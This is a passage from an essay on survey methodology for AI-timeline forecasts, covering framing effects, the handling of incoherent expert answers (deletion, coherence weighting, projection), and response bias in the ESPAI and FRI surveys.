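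Alternatively, many respondents may never have considered the question and may construct an answer on the spot based on its wording. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, one option above having thought "enough to have my own views". If lack of thought is the cause, the gaps between answers to different wordings should be smaller among people who have thought about the question more. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else. That result doesn't test the prediction, because two groups can give the same median answer to one wording and still differ in how much a new wording would change their answers. A better test would compare the HLMI–FAOL gap at each level of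 prior thought.

### Testing and explaining the questions

The ESPAI team tested its questions by having trial respondents explain aloud, as they took the survey, what the questions meant and how they were working out their answers. This is a good way to find misreadings. For example, a respondent who says "so that leaves 20% for after 2045" has clearly mistaken cumulative probabilities for separate ones. Framing effects are harder to catch, because a trial respondent who sees only one wording can explain it sensibly. The gaps in ESPAI have persisted despite the testing.

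Surveys can also explain the probability scale before asking for numbers. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents they would be estimating the likelihood of an event "having happened by a certain year", and explained what 0%, 50% and 100% meant, including that 0% meant certainty that the event would never occur. This may be one reason the format gap disappeared among the researchers they surveyed, but testing that would require a survey that gives the explanation to a random half of its respondents.

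Experimental evidence supports changing how people enter their answers. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) asked a representative Dutch sample about the probability of dying, catching flu and other health events. Compared with an empty box, a visual scale from 0% to 100% reduced the use of 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people less comfortable with numbers. So did a scale with a magnifier for fine adjustment. The respondents were laypeople, and answers from all three methods correlated with health behaviour and outcomes, so the higher share of round answers did not by itself make the empty box a bad instrument.

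### Asking twice and showing the curve

Researchers could also ask one person the same question in both timing formats, but ESPAI doesn't do this because it could confuse people. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, used a design that avoids most of the confusion. They recruited 1,147 people online for seven surveys, five of which included forecasting tasks. Each participant answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats swapped, and other sets in between.

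An AI survey could do the same, asking for years in one month and probabilities a few months later. It would need a comparison group that answers in the same format both times, because people's answers also change for other reasons. Suppose the people who switch from years to probabilities lower their figure for year 20 by 18 points on average, and the people who repeat the probability format lower theirs by 3. The format then accounts for about 15 points, and the other 3 reflect news or second thoughts.

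Survey software can also show respondents what their answers imply. If someone gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, a straight line between the first two points implies a 23% chance within 10 years. Respondents who were asked directly for the probability within 10 years gave a median of 10%. A person who finds 23% too high can revise their answers before submitting them. But the software supplies the shape of the curve, and a respondent without a firm view may accept it.

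Drawing a distribution can help laypeople describe it accurately, at least when there is a right answer. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay Understanding of Probability Distributions*, showed participants a series of numbers and then asked about their distribution. Participants who built the whole distribution in a simple graphical tool described it more accurately than those who answered direct questions about averages and percentiles. Reporting numbers one has just seen is much easier than forecasting AI, so the result supports using the tool to express a belief but is little evidence of whether the belief is accurate.

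The most thorough option is a structured interview. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed one such protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), for a small group of experts and a trained facilitator. The group first reviews the evidence and agrees on exactly what quantity it is judging. Each expert then privately writes down a plausible range, a median and usually the quartiles (the values that the true answer has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below). The facilitator fits a probability curve to each person's answers and shows the curves to the group. After a discussion, the experts agree on one curve that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them.

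A facilitated session deals with misread definitions and obvious contradictions because the facilitator can notice them. Asking for the range before the median is also meant to stop experts from anchoring on their best guess. The evidence that the full protocol makes forecasts more accurate is weaker than the case for its individual steps, and the protocol takes too long for a large survey. ESPAI takes about 15 minutes per person, or roughly 700 hours for its 2,778 respondents in 2023. A three-hour session for each of them would take more than 8,000 hours, not counting the facilitators' time.

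Discussion doesn't always change minds. From June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts) debated the risk of catastrophe in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). According to FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even though the tournament paid them for persuading others. One participant wrote under the announcement that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning, so a live session might work better than written comments.

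### Percentages against "1 in X"

FRI also found what may be the largest wording effect in this field. In the report on the tournament, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues describe a survey of 912 American college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X" after giving them examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

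The answers for extinction from any cause are only 5 percentage points apart, but they are 13.6 apart in log-odds, more than four times the gap of 3.0 between HLMI and FAOL at year 20. Whether a respondent meant 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million would barely change an average of percentages, but it might change a decision about how much to spend on preventing the event.

The follow-up both changed the format and added examples, so we can't tell which change moved the answers. One example was the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, and the median answer was close to that, as we would expect if people anchored on the examples. Percentages may also be an anchor, because a scale from 0 to 100 makes 5% look small. An experiment could separate the effects with four groups, using percentages or "1 in X", each with and without examples.

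The follow-up's participants were members of the public. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, most of whom already had considered views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but a smaller effect could still be very large. If the format lowered experts' estimates by a factor of 750 instead of 750,000, their median would fall from 6% to about 1 in 12,500. The employee also said that the effect had surprised the team, and that there had been very little research on how forecasters handle low probabilities.

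AI Impacts doubts that its own extinction figures have this problem. A respondent who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so rounding does not easily explain an answer of 5%. Many respondents gave much higher numbers, which are even harder to explain this way. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, even though they were the most likely to have come across other small probabilities. AI Impacts also knows of only one case in which the effect appeared, and says the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones.

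This is a good reply to the claim that respondents round tiny numbers up to 5%. It is less effective against the possibility that some respondents have no number in mind and choose 5% because it feels low on the scale. For timelines, this problem is worst at the tails of the distribution. Someone who gives FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years might say 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000 if asked for odds. The question format matters much less for the 50% date, since "1 in 2" and "50%" are equally familiar.

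### The dispute over the expert panel's scenarios

In 2025 FRI began a monthly survey of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In one question, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario "as best matching the general level of AI progress". FRI's report presented the answers as probabilities, with the average expert giving a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

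In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected to the survey's range of scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this close to artificial general intelligence and argued that making it the lowest option could anchor respondents on fast progress.

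She later added that a forecast of a vote share is not a probability. Suppose an expert sees a 25% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Their expected share is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30%, but the most likely share is 10%. The expert could reasonably enter 30% or 10%, or could misread the question and enter 25%, and the report would treat any of these as their probability of rapid progress. One of the panel's own forecasters admitted in the discussion that they had misunderstood what the question was estimating.

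Connacher Murphy, who helped write the FRI report, replied with the caveat that staff forum posts are not official positions of the institute. He agreed that the report should have said "best matching" in its results, since a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still match that scenario best. He defended the vote-share format because it gives FRI something to score in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress has been. He said that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. By early December 2025, FRI had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

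The correction fixed the description of the result but left open whether the range of scenarios had influenced respondents' answers. Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to FRI, argued that respondents would have put more weight on the slow scenario if they had considered it a high bar. Bouchard answered that nobody can tell from one version of a question how much its wording matters. If 95% had gone to the slow scenario, people could have taken that as proof that respondents saw through the framing, so no result would count against the question.

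Bouchard's logic is right, but it doesn't show that the effect was large. Adding a fourth scenario for very slow progress might create its own distortion. If 30% of the weight in each answer comes from splitting probability equally among the scenarios, the new one would get 7.5% even from people who thought it impossible. The cleanest test is to give random halves of the panel different sets of scenarios. Murphy said that LEAP includes tests of framing.

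The exchange also shows that informed people can read the same text very differently. Bouchard saw the slow scenario as close to general intelligence, Tereick thought most of it was near what AI could already do in 2025, and Murphy reported that some people believed it had already happened. People with such different readings could give very different forecasts for 2030 even if they agreed completely about the future.

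### Does a forced correction improve the belief?

Survey software can easily reject impossible answers, such as cumulative probabilities that fall from 50% to 30% to 20%. A respondent who had meant separate periods could then enter 50%, 80% and 100%, but others could put the same numbers in rising order or, in a hurry, write 50% in every box. All three sets are coherent, and without a record of the original answers the researchers wouldn't know there had been a problem.

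A correction can also make a forecast worse. A respondent who says 30% within 10 years and 20% within 20 could fix the contradiction by raising the second figure to 30%. This improves their total Brier score from 1.13 to 0.98 if AI arrives within 10 years, but worsens it from 0.13 to 0.18 if AI hasn't arrived by year 20. Replacing both figures with their average would avoid this, but people who revise their own answers have no reason to do that.

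Respondents often want to fix contradictions when they see them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked laboratory participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. When participants' choices broke a rule they had endorsed, many revised the choices to fit the rule. This suggests that some inconsistencies are mistakes by the person's own standards. However, unlike a forecast, a lottery choice can't be checked against a later outcome to see whether revising it made it more accurate.

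*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) provides evidence on accuracy, though for past dates rather than forecasts. Students estimated when historical events took place. Some then imagined that their first answer was wrong, thought about why, and gave another. The average of their two answers was more accurate than the first alone, and the gain was larger than for students who simply answered again. Thinking of reasons for being wrong brought in new information, and the students did not have to make their answers agree.

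An AI survey could apply this by asking "Why might these two answers differ?" before allowing any change, and keeping both the original and revised answers. A respondent who puts HLMI in 2045 and FAOL in 2100 might reply that robots will lag behind software, which explains the gap, or that they forgot about robots when they answered about tasks, which is a reason to move HLMI later. Researchers would learn more from either reply than from a date changed to get past an error message. They could test whether the question improves forecasts by asking it of a random half of respondents and comparing the two halves' accuracy on milestones due within a year or two.

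## Should inconsistent answers be thrown out or given less weight?

Some respondents will give answers that break the rules of probability, no matter how clearly the questions are worded. Analysts can delete those answers or give them less weight, but either choice changes whose views the group forecast reflects.

### The case for deleting them

Nobody can yet check a forecast of HLMI (every task) against the outcome, so a contradiction is one of the few signs of a bad answer that analysts can see. It often means the respondent misread the question or wasn't paying attention. In 2023, ESPAI paid $50 for about 15 minutes' work, which gives some people a reason to type anything. Someone who types three different numbers at random will put them in rising order only one time in six, so a check for falling probabilities catches most of these people. Analysts can also set the rule before they see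 any data, and they don't have to guess what anyone meant.

Deleting inconsistent answers is also more honest than repairing them if experts have no settled view about dates, a more radical reading that Adamczewski mentions. If an expert without a view answers 50% within 10 years and 30% within 20, an analyst who replaces both answers with 40% creates a forecast that nobody holds.

But if unstable answers show that people have no belief, far more people lack one than the check can catch. Almost everyone whose answers produced the 56-year gap between HLMI and FAOL (every occupation) gave them in a possible order and so passed the check. A researcher may also have a good idea of which technical problems remain but no skill at turning that into a number of years, in which case their answers are poor evidence but not worthless.

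### What the surveys deleted

Grace and colleagues list the timing answers, each a set of three numbers, that they deleted from the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI.

| Reason for deletion | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fall over time | 92 | 555 |
| Probabilities sum to 100, and the person gave falling ones elsewhere | 27 | 117 |
| Incomplete | 79 | 568 |
| No numeric probability | 6 | 21 |
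| No numeric year | 15 | 95 |
| All answers before deletion | 5,218 | 17,793 |

If no answer is counted in two rows of the table, Grace and colleagues deleted 4.2% of the answers in 2022 and 7.6% in 2023. Contradictions, meaning falling probabilities, affected 3.1% of answers in 2023, less than half of the total deleted. These came from 206 of the 2,752 people who answered timing questions, and the team kept those people's other answers unless they also looked like a misreading. Elsewhere, the same appendix gives the number of people with falling probabilities as 196 instead of 206, and the number who also lost answers summing to 100 as 7 instead of 67. These differences are too small to matter for the forecast, but finding the exact figures would require a recount from the published data.

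Analysts also need a rule for very distant years. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced "never" with 100 million years and found that the exact number didn't affect their results. For the 2022 survey, they had used the latest year that any other respondent gave, which also kept the sceptics in the sample.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, discarded answers that meant "never", although "never" is a coherent answer. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about five scenarios, the easiest being AI systems that can collectively do half of the tasks people are paid for. They took any date more than 5,000 years away to mean "never" and excluded it because they could not analyse it numerically. Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave such a date for each of the two hardest scenarios, in which AI can do 99% of tasks.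 Only 7 others gave misordered or blank answers to any scenario, so the rule for "never" affected about twice as many people as the rules for errors did.

If those 15 people belong at the late end of the ranking, removing them makes the 75th-earliest of the full group's 164 dates the new median. That date is the 46th percentile of the full group, so the median barely shifts. Later percentiles shift more, with the 90th percentile of the remaining group being only the 82nd percentile of the full group.

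Dreksler and colleagues made a similar choice when they designed their survey on subjective experience in AI, since respondents who gave years could not answer "never". The AI researchers they surveyed had a median 50% date of 2050 but a mean of 2101. Deleting the most distant years could move the mean by decades while hardly changing the median.

### Whom the rule removes

Deleting responses in which the probability falls at later dates favors early forecasts, because honest respondents with long timelines are more likely to give such responses by accident. If each answer is the respondent's belief plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale, a belief of 30% produces an answer between 21% and 41% about two times in three.

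One expert believes that AI has a 10% chance of arriving by year 10 and a 30% chance by year 20. In log-odds, these are −2.20 and −0.85, which are 1.35 apart. With independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 = 0.71. Reversing the order therefore takes a swing of at least 1.9 standard deviations, which happens about 3% of the time. Another expert believes the chances are 1% and 2%. In log-odds, these are −4.60 and −3.89, which are 0.70 apart, so the errors reverse them about 16% of the time.

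In a sample with 500 experts of each kind, deleting inconsistent answers leaves about 486 with the short timeline and 420 with the long one. The average belief for year 20 rises from 16% to 17%. The remaining answers are also slightly distorted, because a pair of answers is more likely to pass the consistency check if errors push the two apart. For experts whose two beliefs are 1% and 2%, the typical remaining answers are about 0.9% and 2.2%.

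The rule removes people whose curves are flat in log-odds. An expert who believes 98% and 99% will also give them in the wrong order 16% of the time. But flat answers in these surveys are far more often low, like the median answers for FAOL.

Whether to delete reversed answers depends on what share of them come from careless people. Suppose 10% of the sample answer at random, and so reverse two numbers half the time. If everyone else believes the two probabilities are 10% and 30%, about two thirds of the reversals come from careless people, so deletion mostly removes careless answers. If everyone else believes they are 1% and 2%, only about a quarter do, so deletion mostly removes answers from people who were trying. The same rule could therefore be sensible for HLMI but harmful for FAOL.

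The assumed error of 0.5 is probably too large for ESPAI. With independent errors of that size, a respondent who believed the median HLMI figures (10%, 30% and 50%) would give falling probabilities about 14% of the time. In 2023, 3% of all answers had falling probabilities, or about 6% if nearly all of the falling answers came from the half of the sample that gave probabilities. People can see all three boxes at once and will usually put the numbers in order, so their errors are not independent. Smaller errors make reversals rarer but spread them more unevenly across experts. With a standard deviation of 0.25, an expert who believes 1% and 2% reverses them 2.3% of the time, while one who believes 10% and 30% does so about once in 15,000 attempts.

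Rounding weakens this selection by turning some reversals into ties, which ESPAI accepts. With the original error of 0.5, the expert who believes 1% and 2% reverses the order 16% of the time without rounding, and about 7% of the time when rounding to whole percentages. If both experts round to the nearest 5%, each reverses the order about 2% of the time. Someone who answers 0% for every year passes every check, whether they have thought hard about the question or want to finish quickly.

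Deleting answers must have little effect on the ESPAI forecast, because the team deletes so few. If the team removed 6% of those who gave probabilities, and their answers averaged 20 points below everyone else's, the group average would rise by 1.2 points. The gap between HLMI and FAOL by 2047 is more than 30 points.

So far, there is no sign that people with long timelines are worse forecasters, which might have been a reason to welcome losing them. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than people who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant.

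### Giving contradictory answers less weight

Coherence weighting is a compromise. The analyst finds the coherent set of answers closest to what the expert said, and the further away it is, the less the expert counts. If the expert's answers are a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the nearest coherent answers are c₁, c₂ and c₃, the squared distance is

d² = (a₁ − c₁)² + (a₂ − c₂)² + (a₃ − c₃)²

and the expert's weight is

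w = e^(−λd²)

λ sets how severe the penalty is. At λ = 0 all experts count equally. As λ grows, the method approaches throwing out inconsistent experts' answers, because only experts with d = 0 keep any weight. The group forecast for a year is the weighted average of the experts' coherent answers.

Here are three invented experts, with λ = 20.

| Answers for years 10, 20 and 40 | Nearest coherent answers | d² | Weight |
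|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 50% | unchanged | 0 | 1 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.047 | 0.39 |
| 0%, 0%, 0% | unchanged | 0 | 1 |

For year 20, the group forecast is 21% with equal weights, 18% with coherence weights and 15% with the contradictory answers deleted. Whether 18% is the best of these depends on why the second expert's answers fall for later years. If the expert gave a separate probability for each period, they meant 80% by year 20, and reducing the weight on their answer of 33% doesn't correct the mistake.

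Weighting on the probability scale penalises people with long timelines less than deletion does. If someone answers 2% and then 1%, each answer is only half a percentage point from coherence, so d² is 0.00005 and the weight is 0.999. Someone who answers 50% and then 33% gets a weight of 0.75. In log-odds, however, both pairs are about 0.7 apart, so an analyst who measured distance on that scale would penalise them equally. Whether weighting repeats deletion's bias against long timelines therefore depends on the scale.

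Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) tested this kind of weighting in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*. They used nearly half a million probability estimates that roughly 16,000 people had made about the 2008 US presidential election. These people judged combinations of events as well as single ones, so they had many chances to contradict themselves. For example, it is incoherent to give a candidate a 60% chance of winning Ohio and a 70% chance of winning both Ohio and Florida. People with larger contradictions tended to have worse Brier scores, and giving them less weight made the combined forecasts more accurate.

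Wang and colleagues also tried weighting people by how close they were to the group's consensus. This is riskier for AI timelines because, if most of the field is wrong, it gives the least weight to the people who recognized the error.

Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, collected extra judgements to measure coherence. Their participants gave probabilities for sets of related statements with known answers. If someone gives 70% to a statement and 50% to its negation, for example, the nearest coherent pair is 60% and 40%, because the two must add up to 100%. Karvetski and colleagues moved each person's answers to the nearest coherent set, then gave more weight to people who had needed less adjustment. The result was up to 30% more accurate than a simple average, a figure that includes the gains from both the adjustment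 and the weights.

The method also helped with people who write 50% when they mean "I don't know". If someone gives 50% to each of three statements, only one of which can be true, the total of 150% shows that they didn't mean 50% as a probability.

### Do coherent people forecast better?

Good forecasters seem to be at least as coherent as other people. In *How Generalizable Is Good Judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues gave laboratory tests to superforecasters, less accurate forecasters and undergraduates with no forecasting experience. The superforecasters equalled or beat the others on coherence. This doesn't show how well coherence would identify the better forecasters in a sample of AI researchers, since superforecasters differ from undergraduates in many other ways.

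Coherence and accuracy could plausibly be linked for two reasons, which have different implications for AI. One is that some people make larger random errors than others. Their answers contradict one another more often and are further from what they believe, so giving those answers less weight reduces noise. This could apply to any subject, including AI timelines.

Knowledge can also make people coherent. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia gives 100% to that statement and 0% to its negation without trying to be consistent. Someone who is unsure has to choose two numbers in between, which may not add up to 100%. So coherence on quiz questions partly measures who knows the answer. The same is true to a lesser degree of elections, where people who follow the polls know which states are safe. Coherence in HLMI forecasts can't measure this kind of knowledge, because nobody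 knows when HLMI will arrive.

The size of this second effect determines how much of the reported gain would carry over to a survey about AI. Researchers could estimate it by comparing quiz questions that almost nobody knows the answer to with questions that many people do. If coherence still predicts accuracy on the harder questions, the case for using it on AI timelines is much stronger.

### Would the method work on existing AI surveys?

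ESPAI's questions reveal few inconsistencies that coherence weighting could use. In 2023, more than 92% of those who answered timing questions never gave falling probabilities. They would all get full weight, so the weighted forecast would be almost the same as ESPAI's existing one. The method for spotting "I don't know" answers also fails, because someone who writes 50% for every year passes the check for falling probabilities.

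A survey designed for coherence weighting would need more overlapping questions. For example, it could ask for the probability that HLMI arrives within 20 years and, several pages later, the probability that it does not. Someone who answers 30% and 50% has made an error that the current questions can't detect. But each extra question takes up respondents' time, and people who remember their earlier answer may subtract it from 100, in which case the second answer would not test whether their beliefs are coherent.

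Asking the same person about both HLMI and FAOL would reveal much larger contradictions, but it is less clear that those answers deserve a penalty. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 30% chance by year 20 and FAOL 2%, the medians from 2023. If FAOL can't come later than HLMI, the nearest coherent answer is 16% for both. That makes d² 0.039, and with λ = 20 the weight is 0.46, so a person with typical answers would lose more than half their influence. They might deserve to if the two answers are careless, but if they misread FAOL as requiring adoption, the penalty would have little to do with their judgement of AI progress.

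Researchers also have to choose λ. Karvetski and colleagues could compare different weights because they knew which statements were true. For AI, researchers would have to choose λ using milestones that resolve within a few years and hope that the same value suits forecasts decades ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues included four questions about near-term milestones to assess their respondents' forecasting ability, such as whether highly autonomous vehicles would be available by the end of 2019. Researchers can also use questions like these to weight people directly by accuracy, but four outcomes are too few to separate skill from luck. They can measure coherence on the day of the survey, without waiting for outcomes.

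For existing surveys, the sensible choice is to delete clearly unusable answers, keep answers of "never", and publish the forecast with and without the contradictory answers. The two versions should be close when only a few percent of answers are contradictory, but readers need to know if they aren't.

### Who answers in the first place

In ESPAI's December 2024 round, far more people failed to reply than had their answers deleted. According to Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. The rate had been 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The team then removed 23% of the responses, leaving 1,580, because it had invited those people by mistake, not because their answers were incoherent. This step could affect comparisons with the 2023 round, since Grace and colleagues don't list it among that year's deletions.

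A low response rate can bias the forecast however large the sample is. Suppose the people who reply put the probability of HLMI by some year at 50% on average, and the people who don't reply would have put it at 40%. If 10% of people reply, the average for everyone surveyed would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 40% = 41%.

AI Impacts argues that a response rate of 10% to 15% is normal for this kind of survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that the ESPAI team recruited competently, but the people who replied may still think differently from those who didn't.

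Grace and colleagues tried to make participation depend less on people's opinions. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In 2023, they offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, and when the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, they offered everyone the money. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so the sample was not mainly people with a special interest in timelines.

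Some people refuse surveys because of their views. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that this might explain 10% of refusals, though it considers that figure unlikely. Even at 10%, the effect would be modest. With a 15% response rate, these people would make up 8.5% of those invited. If they gave HLMI a 20% chance by 2047 and everyone else gave it 50%, the average across everyone invited would be about 47%.

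Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

The published figures are enough to estimate how one group's lower response rate affected the forecast. People who took their first degree in Asia made up 39% of those who answered the HLMI question and gave their region. They were 84% as likely to respond as the average, so they made up about 46% of those invited. They also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Restoring the missing 7 percentage points would make the overall forecast about 0.8 years earlier (0.07 × 11).

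This correction moves the forecast in the opposite direction from the one a common worry about these surveys would suggest. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns in its section on expert surveys that selection may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. That could still be true, because people who doubt that AI will get far are less likely to become AI researchers, and comparing respondents with non-respondents can't detect this.

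The choice of whom to invite can matter much more than who replies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a survey by Toby Walsh that found median 50% dates of 2065 and 2061 for two groups of experts, and 2039 for readers of an article about a poker-playing AI. In their own survey, people at a conference on human-level AI gave shorter timelines than people at two general AI conferences. They report that the human-level AI group also had the higher completion rate, 50.6% against 37.5%, but their own counts show it had the lower one, with 45 of 120 people (37.5%) against 119 of 286 (41.6%). The human-level AI group made up 27% of the final sample, a share that depended mostly on how many email addresses the team had collected at each event.

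ESPAI avoids this problem by inviting every author it can find at its chosen venues, but the people building the most advanced systems publish there less than they used to. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks this probably left researchers at frontier AI companies under-represented in the December 2024 round. If industry researchers were also as reluctant to reply as they were in 2023, the shortfall is larger.

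Undersampling researchers at frontier companies matters more for some uses of a survey than others. Suppose these researchers are 10% of the field and give an 80% chance of HLMI by 2042, while the other 90% give 50%. The field's average is 53%. If frontier researchers are only 2% of the sample, the survey reports 50.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. But someone who thinks these researchers know more, because they have seen unreleased systems, will want to see the 80%, which an average would hide even if the sample were perfectly representative. Someone who thinks their jobs and shares make them too optimistic will also want their answers reported separately. That requires recruiting enough frontier researchers to report as a group, which is getting harder to do from lists of conference authors.

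## How can inconsistent answers be treated as noisy measurements?

Deleting a contradictory answer throws away the information it contains. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) compares an inconsistent expert to a surveyor whose measurements contradict the laws of geometry. If the three measured angles of a triangle add up to 181 degrees, the surveyor assumes that each is slightly off and looks for the triangle that fits them best. Analysts can treat probabilities the same way. Projection replaces the answers with the nearest coherent set, and reconciliation uses a model of the errors to estimate the belief behind the answers.

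### Moving answers to the nearest coherent set

Suppose an expert gives AI a 20% chance of arriving within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 60% within 40. The smallest correction, measured by the sum of the squared changes, replaces the first two figures with their average, 17.5%, and leaves the 60% unchanged. If averaging leaves a later probability below an earlier one, the analyst averages again. For example, 20%, 15% and 16% become 17.5%, 17.5% and 16%, and then 17% for all three horizons.

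The repair improves the total Brier score no matter when AI arrives, as it did for the earlier pair of 30% and 20%. It doesn't change the 60%, so the table covers only the answers for years 10 and 20. The table's last column shows a different repair.

| When AI arrives | 20% and 15% (original) | 17.5% and 17.5% | 16% and 19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After year 20, or never | 0.0625 | 0.0613 | 0.0617 |
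| Between years 10 and 20 | 0.763 | 0.711 | 0.682 |
| Within 10 years | 1.3625 | 1.3613 | 1.3617 |

Geometry explains why this always works. The three answers can be plotted as a point in a cube, and the four possible outcomes (arrival within 10 years, in years 10 to 20, in years 20 to 40, or later or never) are four of its corners. Coherent answers are weighted averages of those corners and form a convex solid. For example, the repaired answers put a weight of 17.5% on the first 10 years, nothing on the next 10, 42.5% on years 20 to 40 and 40% on later or never. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the answers to the corner for the outcome that occurs. Moving incoherent answers to the nearest point of the solid brings them closer to every point in it, including all four corners, so the score falls whichever outcome occurs.

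Bruno de Finetti proved this for the Brier score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the result to every continuous proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if people expect their best score when they state what they really believe. The Brier score is proper, so someone who believes 60% expects a smaller penalty if they say 60% (0.24) than if they say 65% (0.2425). If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, they would expect 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.47 for saying 65%, so they would do better by exaggerating. Predd and colleagues also proved the converse, that no rival set of answers is certain to do at least as well as a coherent one. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines how far the conditions on the scoring rule can be relaxed.

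The nearest coherent set depends on the scoring rule. Another common rule, the logarithmic score, penalises forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Hess and Levine (2024) show in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* that under this rule, the best single replacement for several estimates of one event is the geometric mean of their odds. Pooling 20% and 15% this way gives 17.4%, close to their average of 17.5%. But if an expert says 10% within 10 years and 0.1% within 20, the Brier score would give 5% for both years and the logarithmic score would give 1%.

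### How much is the guarantee worth?

If the second answer is lower than the first by d, replacing both with their average improves the total Brier score by d²/2, plus a further d if AI arrives between the two dates. In the example d is 0.05, so the improvement is 0.051 if AI arrives in the second decade and 0.00125 otherwise. Hess and Levine give the general version, in which the gain is at least the distance between the original and repaired answers. That distance is close to zero when the original answers are almost coherent.

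Other changes can affect the score much more than the repair does. If AI has not arrived by year 40, lowering the 60% to 50% would have improved the score by 0.11, or 88 times as much as the repair. The expert could not have known that in advance, and the change would have worsened the score by 0.09 if AI had arrived by then. The repair cannot worsen the score in either case.

The guarantee covers only the total score, so individual answers can get worse. For example, if AI arrives within 10 years, the expert's original 20% for year 10 was better than the repaired 17.5%. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for someone who needs only the probability for year 10.

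The theorem also doesn't single out the average. As the table shows, 16% and 19% also beat the original answers in every case. They do better than the average if AI arrives in the second decade and slightly worse otherwise. Swapping the original answers, to give 15% and 20%, never does worse than the original and does better if AI arrives in the second decade. The choice between these repairs depends on how the analyst thinks the error arose. An analyst who thinks the expert typed the numbers into the wrong boxes should swap them, while one who thinks both answers are noisy estimates of similar beliefs should average them.

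Projection has made forecasts considerably more accurate in tests with known outcomes. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues used five panels of 17 to 47 people who had forecast stock prices, economic indicators, basketball games, and house prices and pollution in Houston. Each person judged 34 events, 24 of which combined two simpler events. Repairing each person's answers separately improved the average Brier score by 9% to 19%.

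Repair was certain to improve the Brier score, so a more informative measure is the average probability people gave to events that happened minus the average they gave to events that didn't. Repair isn't guaranteed to raise this difference, but it did in all five panels. For the business students who forecast stocks, the difference rose from 0.064 to 0.109. Their repaired forecasts were still poor, because their average Brier score improved from 0.309 to only 0.273, and answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25.

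ESPAI's answers need much less repair, since only about 3% of its 2023 timing answers gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one. It is harder to give consistent probabilities for combinations of events. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked undergraduates about simple and complex weather events, and none of the students gave coherent answers.

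### Panels whose members answer different questions

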